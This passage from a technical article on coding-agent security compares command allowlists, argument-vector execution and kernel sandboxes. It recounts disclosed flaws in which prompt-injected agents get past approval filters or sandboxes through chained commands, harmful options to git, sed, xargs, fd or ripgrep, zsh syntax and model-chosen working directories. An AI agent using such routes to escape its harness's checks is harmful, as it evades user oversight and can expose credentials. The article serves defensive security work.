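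**Starting a program from an argument vector** removes the second interpretation, the one made by the shell. The model supplies a list such as `cat`, `my plan.txt`, and the harness passes it to the kernel, so a semicolon in the second item is just part of a file name. The harness needs no list of dangerous characters, but it loses pipes, wildcards and redirection. Its programmers have to offer replacements, such as a search tool that accepts file patterns, and models have to supply argument lists instead of the shell command lines they learned from. The method gives no protection if the first item is a shell.

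OpenClaw has combined the last two approaches. After a flaw report, version 2026.2.23 began working out the expected argument vector, checking it against the allowlist, and rebuilding the command from it, according to OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q*. For automatically approved commands, the original text never reaches the shell. For some simple programs, OpenClaw also treats the arguments as literal text, so a `*` or a variable can't bring in another file, according to *Exec approvals*, another page of its documentation.

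For a general coding agent, rebuilding the command seems the best of these choices. It keeps the shell syntax that models write, and if the filter misparses a line, the shell runs the command as the filter parsed it, not as the attacker intended. A tool with a narrow job, such as running one test program, doesn't need shell syntax and should take an argument vector instead.

### The same flaw in sixteen products

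The errors in Claude Code, Roo Code and OpenClaw are common. *Bad Vibes*, a talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman for the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference, lists 26 command-injection flaws that they reported in 16 coding agents. Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro had four each, Cursor had three, Gemini CLI and Roo Code had two each, and the other eleven had one each. The simplest attacks joined a forbidden command to an approved one with `&&` or a pipe. Others put the forbidden command inside the approved command's arguments, where the shell ran it as a substitution.

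Those 26 reports had produced seven CVE numbers. Five were reserved but not yet public, and both public ones were for Claude Code. A company that compared agents by searching the CVE catalogue would have found flaws in Claude Code but none of Kiro's four. The researchers also concluded that a short list of CVEs probably doesn't mean a lack of flaws. Their own counts can't be used to rank the products either, because they don't show how long the two researchers spent on each one. The spread across 16 products is better evidence, since it makes carelessness at one company an unlikely explanation.

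The case study is Gemini CLI on Windows, where Google had to repair the filter twice. The harness was meant to analyse commands for PowerShell, Microsoft's newer shell, but a bug made it always start the older one, `cmd`. It then fell back on checking whether the line began with an allowed command. If the user had allowed `dir`, which lists a directory, a line could begin with `dir` and continue with anything.

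After the first fix, Gemini CLI ran each line through PowerShell's own parser and extracted every element of the type "command" from the resulting tree. This caught a second command after a semicolon. But a PowerShell line can also call functions of .NET, the software platform beneath it, and the parser doesn't classify those calls as commands. The researchers wrote a line with an approved `dir` followed by a .NET call that started another program. The filter found only the `dir` command and approved the line.

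The parser was PowerShell's own, so it parsed the command correctly. Google's programmers had wrongly assumed that only elements labelled as commands could start a program. A filter that refused every unrecognised type of element, as finisky describes for Claude Code, would have prompted the user about the .NET call.

### Bash, zsh and PowerShell

A list of dangerous characters is only right for one shell. Four characters show how far the common ones differ:

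| Character | Bash | zsh | PowerShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| backtick | begins a command substitution | begins a command substitution | makes the next character special or literal |
| backslash | makes the next character literal | makes the next character literal | ordinary text, used in Windows paths |
| `@` before a parenthesis | can begin a file-name pattern | ordinary text | begins a list, whose contents PowerShell evaluates |
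| `=` at the start of a word | ordinary text | inserts the path of the program named after it | ordinary text |

In *Command allowlist prompting for strange commands*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply explains that PowerShell users write a line break as a backtick followed by `n`. Cursor's filter treated the `n` as a separate command and asked for approval. The suggested workaround was to switch to a different shell. This error caused only needless prompts, but missing a real command would be dangerous.

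Claude Code had this kind of flaw with zsh, the default shell on Macs since 2019. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes how its Bash validation mishandled zsh's "clobber" syntax, a form of redirection that overwrites a file even if the user has told the shell to protect existing ones. For zsh users only, an injected command could write outside the working directory without a permission prompt. The flaw has a severity score of 7.7 and was fixed in version 2.0.74.

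Parsing a command into a syntax tree has the same limitation if the parser uses the wrong grammar. Tyriar, a developer of Microsoft's VS Code, wrote on GitHub that the editor would parse commands with Tree-sitter from version 1.106. No zsh grammar existed, so VS Code would apply the Bash grammar to zsh and miss commands inside structures that only zsh has. Microsoft's dialog accurately describes this automatic approval as "best effort". Zed's documentation lists more than a dozen compatible shells, including Bash, PowerShell and `cmd`, and each has details that a filter could get wrong.

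A single list of every shell's dangerous characters would block too much harmless input. Refusing backslashes would block most Windows paths, and refusing `@` would block email addresses and many JavaScript package names. A short list of permitted characters, like the one in the pseudocode, works better because letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks are almost always plain text in all three shells. Even with such a list, the same name can run different commands in different shells. In PowerShell on Windows, for example, `cat` is an alias for a built-in command with its own options.

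The harness should therefore choose the shell itself rather than use the user's preferred one. It can start a known shell without the user's startup files, which might redefine `cat`, and check every line against that shell's rules. Ana's aliases would not work in the agent's commands, and some tools that her startup files configure would need to be set up again.

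## How can an allowlisted command still run another program?

Even if Ana's harness rejects every metacharacter and starts exactly the program it approved, that program still interprets its own arguments. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and rejecting metacharacters doesn't block hyphens. Some options make a program write a file or start a second program, even if it normally only reads files. Git, for example, has options to send its output to a file or to compare two versions with an external program. Many programs also take such instructions from configuration files and environment variables, which don't appear in the command.

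Adding a harmful option to an approved command is called argument injection. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes it in three popular agents, left unnamed because disclosure to the vendors was still under way. Most such agents start programs without a shell, but that doesn't prevent this attack. One of the three also refused well-known options for running programs, but didn't restrict the options of `git show` or ripgrep, a fast program for searching files. The researchers used `git show` to write a file and ripgrep to run it, without approval. Chester used the same method on Claude Code, looking for a permitted command and then for an option that would run code.

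### Eight ways past Claude Code's filter

Claude Code used text patterns to decide which commands to run without asking. The patterns rejected certain options as well as metacharacters, so the allowlist of commands depended on denylists of options. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found eight ways to run other commands without approval, collectively assigned CVE-2025-66032.

| Type of error | Program | What went wrong |
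|---|---|---|
| forgotten option | `man`, which displays manuals | the filter missed an option that names a program for showing the page as HTML |
| forgotten option | `sort`, which sorts lines | the filter missed an option that names a program for compressing temporary files |
| forgotten option | `history`, which lists past commands | two options could together add a line of text to any file, such as a shell startup file |
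| abbreviated option | `git ls-remote`, which lists a server's branches | the filter refused an option's full name, but Git also accepts a shortened one |
| built-in language | `sed`, which edits text | its editing language has an instruction that runs a shell command |
| disagreement over a value | `xargs`, which starts another program | the filter mistook that program's name for an option's value |
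| disagreement over a value, with shell expansion | ripgrep | the filter saw one search pattern, which the shell expanded into several arguments |
| shell expansion | `echo`, which prints text | a chain of variables assembled a forbidden command substitution |

The `man` filter refused the short name of this option but accepted its long name, which the programmers had apparently overlooked.

Complete lists of forbidden options would have fixed only the first three flaws. The `sed` attack needed no forbidden option because the harmful instruction was in the editing script. The filter would have had to parse `sed`'s language as well as the shell's to catch it.

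The `xargs` filter permitted only six harmless programs, including `echo` and `grep`. Its pattern allowed a value after every short option, but one of those options takes no value. The filter skipped the word after that option as if it were a value and found a permitted `echo` next, but `xargs` ran the skipped word as a program.

Anthropic fixed the flaws in version 1.0.93 by switching to an allowlist. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) notes that users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared in December. MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), the official record, gives a severity score of 8.7 and attributes the problem to errors in parsing one shell variable and short options. That roughly describes the ripgrep and `xargs` findings but understates how much of the filter was wrong.

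### Codex trusted `git show` by name

Codex ran commands on its safe list without an approval prompt or a sandbox. The list included five Git subcommands (`branch`, `status`, `log`, `diff` and `show`), and Codex didn't examine their arguments. OpenAI had assumed that these commands were harmless whatever their arguments.

*GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, describes how `git show` could write a file. One option set the text it printed, and another sent that text to a file. An injected instruction could make the agent use both to overwrite the repository's Git configuration and name an attacker's program as the tool for comparing versions. The next time Ana or the agent ran `git diff`, Git would start that program with Ana's full privileges. The attack needed no shell metacharacters, and Codex's separate check for dangerous Git commands covered only `git reset` and `git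 rm`.

Bugcrowd, which screened the report for OpenAI, couldn't reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the harness has to limit the damage when the model complies. That is the right standard, since an attacker needs the instruction to work only once.

Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February. According to OpenAI, Git commands that write output to a file, override configuration or delete branches are no longer treated as safe to run automatically. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's database, also lists options that start external diff tools, text converters and pagers. Mend.io scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 on the newer severity scale and 8.6 on the older one, and says it has no CVE number.

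The fix left at least one gap. Backslash Security reports that Codex kept approving `git -C` automatically until version 0.128.0, released on 30 April. That option runs Git in a different directory, where it may load a different repository's configuration.

Fogel suggests refusing Git's output and formatting options, which would have stopped this attack. But his sample code is a short denylist that omits the options for external diff tools and pagers. He acknowledges that someone would have to audit every Git option.

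A match on the safe list removed both the approval prompt and the sandbox, which made the damage worse than it needed to be. A harness can let a listed command skip the prompt and still run it in the sandbox, so that a bad entry doesn't give the command all of Ana's privileges. OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex includes a rule that lets the GitHub command-line tool view or list pull requests outside the sandbox without approval. Such a rule matches only the beginning of the argument list, so it doesn't restrict the options that follow.

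### A search pattern that became an option

Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a related flaw in its tool for finding files by name, which never gave the model a shell. The tool passed the model's search pattern to a program called `fd`. The tool's programmers assumed that `fd` would always treat the pattern as text to look for. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that `fd` treated a pattern beginning with a hyphen as an option, and one of its options runs a program on every file it finds.

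The attacker couldn't pass further arguments to that program, because any spaces stayed part of the same value. But the agent could create workspace files freely, so it could write a script and have the search tool run it.

Antigravity's strictest setting, Secure Mode, was meant to restrict network access, prevent writes outside the workspace and run commands in a sandbox. It didn't stop the attack because the limits applied to shell commands, and the search was a built-in tool that ran before Antigravity checked those limits. Lisichkin reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and Google marked it as fixed on 28 February.

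Trail of Bits had described the same error with the same program the previous October, in an agent it didn't name. Passing arguments as separate strings prevents a value from splitting into two, but the program can still interpret that value as an option. Most programs accept `--` as a marker that everything after it is ordinary text or file names, not options. Neither search tool put that marker before the model's value.

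### A safer rule for ripgrep

Suppose Ana replaces `grep` on her allowlist with ripgrep, whose command is `rg`. It has an option that runs a program on each file before searching it, so approving every line that starts with `rg` would be unsafe. The harness can instead parse the model's words, keep what it recognises and build a new command:

```
flags  = -i, -n, -F, --count         # permitted, without a value
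values = -C with a number up to 20   # permitted, with a value

search(words):                       # the words after "rg"
    options = an empty list
    while the next word begins with "-" and is not "--":
        word = take the next word
        if word is in flags:
            add word to options
        else if word is in values and the next word fits it:
            add word and the next word to options
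        else:
            ask the user and stop
    if the next word is "--":
        drop it
    if no words remain:
        ask the user and stop
    pattern = take the next word
    paths   = the remaining words, or the workspace if none remain
    for each path in paths:
        target = canonicalise(path)
        if that failed, target is outside the root,
           or a deny rule covers target:
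            refuse
    start /usr/bin/rg in an empty environment with the arguments
        --no-config, options, "--", pattern, every target
```

If the model requests `rg -i -C 3 TODO src`, the harness runs `rg` with `--no-config`, `-i`, `-C`, `3`, `--`, `TODO` and `/home/ana/project/src`. The option `-C 3` shows three lines of context around each match.

The parser accepts only exact option names. It doesn't recognise `-in`, which combines two permitted options, or `-C3`, which joins an option to its value, so it prompts the user about both. The extra prompts are inconvenient, but exact matching avoids the parsing mismatches that RyotaK found in the `xargs` filter. A harness could support these forms by implementing ripgrep's parsing rules, but any mistake might let a forbidden option through.

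The marker prevents the search pattern from being read as an option. Trail of Bits recommends the same arrangement for ripgrep, with a few fixed options first, then the marker, then the model's text. In Ana's version, any option the model places after the pattern is treated as a path, which the harness canonicalises and checks.

The harness has to check path arguments the same way it checks a file tool's paths, or `rg` could print Ana's tokens through `notes.txt`. When ripgrep searches a directory, it reads the files below it without the harness checking each one. It doesn't follow symbolic links that it finds during a search unless an option tells it to, and Ana's rule omits that option. But it can still read an ordinary file that a deny rule covers. If there is such a file below the requested directory, the harness has to exclude it from the search or ask for approval.

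The check-to-use race also remains, because ripgrep opens the files itself. Opening each file for ripgrep, as `safe_write` does for the file tool, isn't practical when a search may cover thousands of files.

### Environment and configuration

Ripgrep loads a configuration file if an environment variable gives its path, and that file can contain the forbidden option. The rule therefore uses both an empty environment and `--no-config`. Other variables control where a program looks for helper programs or which libraries it loads, so a harness should pass on only the variables a command needs.

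Cursor had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-22708. Its allowlist checked separate programs such as `git`, but not commands built into the shell, such as `export`, which sets an environment variable for later commands. Daniel Vaughan (2026) explains that an agent hijacked by prompt injection could therefore change the environment without asking the user for approval. A command the user had allowed would then run in that environment.

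Git is harder to make safe because it also reads the repository's configuration, which an attacker may have written. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Command Safety* (2026), since June the Codex command for showing changes has run Git with the system-wide configuration and external diff tools disabled. Neither setting stops Git from using the rest of the repository's configuration.

grith, a company that sells a security proxy for agents, tested a repository whose configuration named a hostile helper program for detecting changed files. An ordinary `git status` ran the helper, and a protection that Git introduced in 2022 didn't prevent it. Only blanking the setting that named the helper worked, and grith says that Claude Code does this on every Git call. But Git has many settings that can name a program, so blanking them one by one is another denylist. For Git, it seems safer to drop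 the prompt for harmless-looking commands but keep the sandbox.

Lists of permitted options can also become long. In *safe-chains 0.110.2*, an open-source command checker documented on docs.rs, the list of permitted Git options has 46 entries before the letter O. The main advantage over a list of forbidden options is that forgetting an entry causes only an unnecessary prompt. The maintainers still have to review the list when Git changes, since a new version may give a permitted option a new effect.

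### Build tools and interpreters

Restricting options doesn't make every command safe. For example, `go test` compiles and runs the tests in a Go project. Trail of Bits exploited one agent using a `go test` option that runs the tests through another program. A list of permitted options would have blocked that option, but an agent can also edit the test files, and `go test` runs whatever code they contain. Checking the command therefore can't reveal whether the tests will upload Ana's access tokens.

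Checking paths doesn't help, because the test files are supposed to be in the workspace. The same problem affects interpreters such as Python and package managers that run a project's scripts. To inspect the code before running it, a harness would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, including any libraries it loads. If Ana allows test commands without approval, she is in effect allowing any code the agent can write.

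Listing every program that can run code is also hard. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews commands that might be dangerous. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found by experiment that a built-in list sends 19 interpreters, script runners and shells to this model even if the user's allowlist would approve them. The list omitted AWK, a text-processing language that can start a shell and is installed on practically every Unix system. A user who allowed AWK for extracting columns from a file would therefore also have allowed it to run any other command without the second model's review. Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

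### Should allowlists replace denylists?

RyotaK concluded from his eight findings that features such as command execution should use allowlists instead of denylists. Chen and Lin's main study supports his view of denylists. They collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects that used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and inferred from each list which file operations its author wanted to block. They then used a language model to generate other commands that would perform the same operations, and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked.

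Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block a given operation, depending on the operation, missed at least one command that could perform it. One project had forbidden six commands that could print files containing secrets, but `cp` and `diff` could print them too. On the researchers' Debian test system, lists would have needed an average of 217 more commands to block every way to read a file, and 54 more to block deletion. These figures are probably underestimates, because the model may have missed some commands.

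A missing entry doesn't always mean that an attack will succeed, because harnesses normally ask the user about a command that appears on neither list. Chen and Lin argue that this adds little protection because users approve 93% of requests. But most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users would approve an attack.

Allowlists can contain unsafe entries. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reports that before version 1.0.4, Claude Code's default list of safe commands was so broad that an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. Codex's rule for `git show` was also an allowlist entry. After Anthropic's change in 1.0.93, the patterns that Chester published from version 2.0.25 still varied in strictness. They allowed `git remote` with one exact option, but let `git status` take any options that contained no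 forbidden character.

The opposing view is that no test of a command's text can reliably predict what the command will do. Trail of Bits calls allowlists "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox. It recommends isolation first, then narrow tools that validate their input and build the command themselves, and allowlists last.

Adversa AI's objection to command filters is that the shell expands and rewrites a command after the filter has inspected it. Rebuilding the argument vector answers that objection because it leaves the shell nothing to reinterpret. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) argues that a policy also has to consider the directory, the configuration and the possible side effects. In the Codex flaw, for example, `git diff` was the same command before and after the attacker changed Git's configuration, but it started the attacker's program only after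 the change. A filter that checks only the command's text has to allow both or block both.

The claim is too broad for a tool like Ana's ripgrep search, whose effects are fairly predictable because the harness controls the options, environment and configuration, and the files it searches are only data. But the claim is correct for the commands coding agents need to build projects, run tests and install libraries. An allowlist of options can therefore reduce prompts for a few file-reading tools, but it shouldn't determine whether a command may run outside the sandbox.

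## How does an operating-system sandbox limit files and commands?

An operating-system sandbox restricts a process while it runs. The harness gives the kernel a set of rules before the command starts, and the kernel applies them whenever the command tries to access a file or open a network connection. The rules therefore limit even a command like `go test`, whose effects a command filter can't determine because they depend on the code in the test files.

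### `notes.txt` under a kernel rule

Suppose Ana's harness starts every shell command under one rule. The command may read system directories such as `/usr`, read and write below `/home/ana/project`, and open nothing else. The agent runs `cat notes.txt`, and `cat` calls the kernel to open that path. The kernel follows the link to `/home/ana/keys.txt`, then applies the rule to that file. The file is outside the permitted directories, so `cat` gets an error instead of Ana's tokens.

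The wording of the command has no influence on the result, as the table shows.

| What the agent runs | What a command filter can see | What the kernel does |
|---|---|---|
| `cat notes.txt` | an approved program and a workspace file | refuses, because the file is `keys.txt` |
| a Python script that opens `../keys.txt` | the name of the script | refuses |
| a program that opens `build/out.txt` while another process replaces `build` with a link | an ordinary workspace path | refuses if the link leads outside |
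| `cat todo.txt`, where `todo.txt` is an existing hard link to `keys.txt` | an approved program and a workspace file | allows (wrong) |

The check-to-use race in the third row fails because the kernel applies the rule during the open call. The hard link still gets through, as it does with a canonical path check. The Linux mechanisms described below prevent a sandboxed command from creating such a link, but one may already be in the workspace.

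### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself without administrator privileges. The harness creates a new process, which restricts itself and then starts the command.

```
before the command starts:
    rules = a new ruleset covering reads, writes,
            creation, deletion and execution
    allow reading and execution below /usr and
        the other system directories
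    allow everything below /home/ana/project
    give up gaining privileges from programs started later
    apply rules to this process          # no way to undo this
    start the command

when the command, or any process it starts, opens a file:
    follow the path to the file
    for each ruleset in force:
        collect the rules on the file, its parent directory,
            and so on up to "/"
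        if they do not grant this access:
            return an error
    open the file
```

For `notes.txt`, the kernel checks for rules on `keys.txt`, `/home/ana`, `/home` and `/`, finds none, and denies access. Each rule is attached to the directory itself rather than to the text of its path, so a link with a different name doesn't change what the rule covers.

Every process that the command starts inherits the ruleset. A process can add another ruleset, but the kernel then allows an access only if both rulesets permit it, so this can only narrow what the process may do. `sudo` and similar programs don't work inside the sandbox because of the step that gives up privileges.

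Landlock doesn't affect files that were already open when the process applied the rules. If the harness has `keys.txt` open and passes the open file handle to the command, the command can read the file. Early versions also couldn't stop a process from truncating a file it wasn't allowed to write, so a confined command could have emptied `keys.txt`. Linux 6.2 fixed this, which is probably why Cursor's *Run Modes* required 6.2 or later in July 2026. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Landlock has since gained limits on TCP ports and, in Linux 6.12, on signals and some local connections. Landlock can't restrict connections by host name.

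### Seccomp

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as `openat` for opening a file and `connect` for making a network connection. Seccomp lets a process install a small filter program that the kernel runs before each system call. The filter can allow the call, return an error or stop the process. Child processes inherit the filter and can't remove it.

A seccomp filter receives the number of the system call and its numeric arguments. For `openat`, the path argument is a memory address, and the filter can't read the text stored there. It therefore can't distinguish `main.py` from `keys.txt`, but it can block whole kinds of system call. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation* describes how Codex allows system calls by default and returns an error for those that open or accept network connections.

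This is a short denylist, but the programmers still have to know every way to reach the network. For example, Linux's `io_uring` interface lets a program queue work for the kernel, including connections, without calling `connect`, so a filter that blocks only `connect` would miss those connections.

### Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system. To let a command read the whole disk but write only in Ana's workspace, it works roughly like this:

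1. It creates a private set of user IDs and a private set of mounts, called namespaces, for the new process.
2. It bind-mounts the computer's root directory as read-only, so every file appears in its usual place but nothing can change.
3. It bind-mounts `/home/ana/project` over the same path, this time writable.
4. It bind-mounts parts of the workspace that need protection, such as `.git`, as read-only on top of that.
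5. It starts the command with this arrangement as its file system.

If the agent tries to write to `notes.txt`, the kernel follows the link to `keys.txt` in the read-only part and returns an error. Reading `notes.txt` succeeds, because step 2 made the whole disk readable. If the harness had mounted only the system directories and the workspace, the link would lead to a path that doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

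Landlock can't do step 4 because its rules only grant access and can't remove access to part of a granted directory. That may be one reason Codex changed its Linux sandbox. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that Codex combined Landlock and seccomp. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed Bubblewrap and seccomp as the default and stated that Codex keeps `.git` read-only inside a writable workspace.

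Bubblewrap needs something to mount over, so protecting a file that doesn't exist yet requires an extra step. According to OpenOxide, Codex finds the first missing part of the path and mounts the empty device `/dev/null` there, so the agent can't create the file. Claude Code puts an empty read-only file where the protected file would be and removes it afterwards. Anthropic warns that if something kills the session first, the empty file stays behind and can prevent Claude Code from saving the user's permission choices.

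Creating the namespaces in step 1 normally takes no special privileges, but Ubuntu has restricted it since version 24.04. Anthropic's instructions exempt only Bubblewrap, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's method is safer because Ubuntu introduced the restriction to keep ordinary programs away from parts of the kernel that have often had flaws.

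### Seatbelt

Apple's Seatbelt uses a profile, a text that allows or denies operations such as reading a file, writing a file or opening a connection, for particular paths or destinations. A program called `sandbox-exec` starts a command under a profile, and the macOS kernel enforces the profile on the command and its child processes. Apple has long marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated, but Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI still use Seatbelt. Cursor also evaluated Apple's App Sandbox, containers and virtual machines before choosing it.

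A harness has to write the real path in a Seatbelt rule. If `~/.claude` is a symbolic link to a settings folder elsewhere, a rule that denies writes to `~/.claude` may not match the file that the kernel reaches. Claude Code therefore denies writes to both the link and the folder.

File rules alone don't confine a command on a Mac, because the command can control other applications through Apple Events, the instructions macOS applications send each other. Claude Code's sandbox profile blocks Apple Events by default. Anthropic warns that allowing them removes the sandbox's protection against running code, since a confined command could then launch other applications outside the sandbox.

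### Sandlock and the price of a sandbox

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox for agents, from Landlock and seccomp. It uses Landlock for rules that the harness can set in advance, such as which directories a command may read, and an ordinary seccomp filter for system calls that it always refuses. When a decision depends on what the command does while running, such as which server it contacts, seccomp pauses the call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

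A supervisor can recreate the check-to-use race if it reads the requested address from the command's memory, approves it and lets the call continue. The kernel then reads the address again, and another thread may have changed it in the meantime. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the original call never runs. It can't start a program on the command's behalf in the same way. When a command tries to start one, the supervisor freezes every process that could alter the call's arguments, reads the arguments and then lets the call continue. If it can't freeze those processes, it refuses the call.

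On a laptop processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, bringing the total to about 6 milliseconds. Docker took about 44 times as long. In an agent session with 300 commands, Sandlock's delay would add up to about 1.5 seconds. Redis, an in-memory database, handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Passing each network message through the supervisor raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible beside a model call that takes at least a tenth of a second.

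Redis is a favourable test because it opens few files while it runs, whereas a build may open thousands. With Landlock alone, opening that many files should add little overhead. But Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the harness accepts them, and the standard form of this feature sends each file operation to the supervisor. Wang and Zheng don't report how long a build takes in that mode. They also tested enforcement with only ten cases, such as a read outside the permitted directories. All ten behaved correctly, but they don't replace testing by someone actively trying to escape the sandbox. One of the two developers works for the company that publishes Sandlock, so independent measurements would be useful.

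Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and won't run with weaker rules on older kernels. It relies on the kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat it, and the paper recommends a microVM for hostile code from many users.

### Why limiting files also means limiting the network

Many products let sandboxed commands read most of the disk, since compilers and other tools need files from many places. If Ana turns on Claude Code's sandbox and changes nothing else, `cat notes.txt` still prints her tokens. The file rules can't control what a command does with data it has read, so a command could send the tokens away in a single web request.

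Anthropic argues that an agent with network limits but no file limits could modify other programs on the machine and use them to gain network access. For example, it could add a command to the user's shell startup file, and the next terminal the user opened would run that command without network limits.

On Linux, Claude Code puts each sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, its Seatbelt profile blocks nearly every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy, a program that forwards network traffic. On both systems, the proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the requested host name against the domains the user has allowed. It normally can't inspect encrypted traffic, so a command may be able to name an allowed host while reaching a different one behind the same service.

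A permitted domain can also be too broad. By default, Cursor's sandbox can reach nearly a hundred domains used for installing software, including `github.com` and all of `googleapis.com`. An attacker can have an account at either, so a command could send them a stolen token through an address that looks routine. Sandlock can restrict a command to particular web paths and request types, but for encrypted traffic the command has to trust a certificate that lets Sandlock read the contents.

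Claude Code can also protect a token that a command needs by giving the command a placeholder, so that anything the command prints or logs contains only the placeholder. The proxy substitutes the real token in requests to hosts the user has chosen. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, this method works for environment variables but not for files, which Claude Code blocks instead.

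Network limits on commands don't cover the rest of the agent. Whatever a command prints goes to the model's provider as part of the conversation. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages also runs outside the sandbox, under its own permission rules, so an attacker could try to use an injected instruction to make the agent fetch a web address that contains an access token.

### Current defaults in four products

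The table gives the default limits on shell commands from each vendor's 2026 documentation, with the month of the version described. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) is the source for what Codex commands can read.

| Product | On by default | Can read | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October) | no | nearly the whole disk | workspace, added directories, a temporary directory | no host until someone allows it |
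| Codex (June) | yes | the whole disk | workspace, temporary directories | off |
| Cursor (November) | yes | most of the disk | workspace, temporary directories | nearly a hundred domains |
| Gemini CLI on macOS (August) | no | most of the disk | project directory | unrestricted |

Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes several stricter profiles for macOS, as well as containers with access only to the project. The default profile would do little to protect Ana's tokens, since a command could read them and send them anywhere.

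Users can restrict which files sandboxed commands can read. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a setting, available since 1 October, that limits reads to the workspace, the system files that common tools need, and paths the user adds. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature that lets Codex users do the same and also deny files by pattern, such as all files whose names end in `.env`. Claude Code can block sandboxed commands from reading the home directory outside the workspace, but it has no built-in list of credential files. Ana would therefore have to name `keys.txt` herself, both in the sandbox's rules and in the permission rules for the file tools.

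The products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required package is missing. In July, Cursor asked for approval before each command if the Linux kernel was too old. Cursor's choice is safer, because a user who has turned on a sandbox expects commands to run inside it.

Vendors promote sandboxes partly as a way to interrupt users less. TrueFoundry cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts in internal testing. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026) cites Cursor's figure that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither report explains how the company measured its figure. The companies may have counted different things, so the figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox prevents more interruptions. Fewer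 prompts help safety only if the sandbox contains the commands that now run without approval.

### A working directory chosen by the model

A kernel enforces the policy it receives, even if the harness built that policy from untrusted input. Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 built theirs this way, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-59532. The model could choose the directory in which a command ran, and Codex treated that directory as the writable root. An injected agent could have chosen a directory outside Ana's workspace and gained permission to write there. The flaw didn't affect the separate block on network access. Version 0.39.0, released in September 2025, fixed it by basing the limit on the directory where the user had started the session.

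Cursor had the same flaw at least until the following spring. Its sandbox granted write access to each command's working directory, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-50548. The tool that ran commands had an optional parameter for that directory, which defaulted to the project. Ravia found that when the model supplied another value, Cursor added it to the Seatbelt profile without checking it.

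An attacker could use this flaw to replace the sandbox helper, as with Cursor's link flaw. Ravia also lists shell startup files and the macOS folder of programs that start at login as possible targets. The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Version 3.0 fixed both flaws.

A harness can let the model choose the working directory as long as the choice doesn't affect the permissions:

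```
when the user starts the session:
    root = canonicalise(the directory the user chose)

run(command, directory):                 # both come from the model
    rules = allow writes below root and nowhere else
    start command in directory, under rules
```

If the model sets a command's working directory to `/home/ana/private`, the command starts there but can't write anything. The sandbox's program and configuration should be outside every writable directory, so that a mistake in one command's rules doesn't disable the sandbox for the next command.

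### Antigravity's allow-by-default profile

A Seatbelt profile can deny everything by default and list exceptions, or allow everything by default and list what to block. Google's Antigravity used the second kind. Cohen and colleagues report that a command could run code outside the sandbox by using operating-system features the profile didn't block. They argue that such a profile has to name every local service, type of mount and way of launching a program that could be misused. Chen and Lin's study of forbidden commands found the same weakness in denylists of commands. The weakness is probably worse in a Seatbelt profile, because each macOS release can add features that an old profile doesn't mention.

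Google accepted the report as a valid security vulnerability but lowered its rating, reasoning that an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing injected instructions. The need for a user to trust such a repository is a weak reason to lower the rating, because developers routinely open other people's repositories and a sandbox exists to limit the damage when the agent follows hidden instructions.

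A sandbox that denies by default can still be permissive. Gemini CLI's default profile starts by denying everything, but then allows most reads and all network access. The advantage of this approach is that users can read the exceptions and remove the ones they don't need.

### Blocked builds and reruns without the sandbox

Starting from denial causes more failures in ordinary work. Cursor's engineers found that many terminal commands need unexpected privileges even for basic test or build steps. Anthropic's troubleshooting list for Claude Code gives a good idea of what breaks:

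- The JavaScript test program Jest can hang, because a file-watching service it uses doesn't work in the sandbox.
- Docker commands fail.
- Most database clients can't connect, even to an allowed host, because they don't use the proxy.
- On macOS, Git can't reach a server over SSH, and some tools written in Go can't verify encrypted connections.
- Some Git merges fail because they would replace a protected file.

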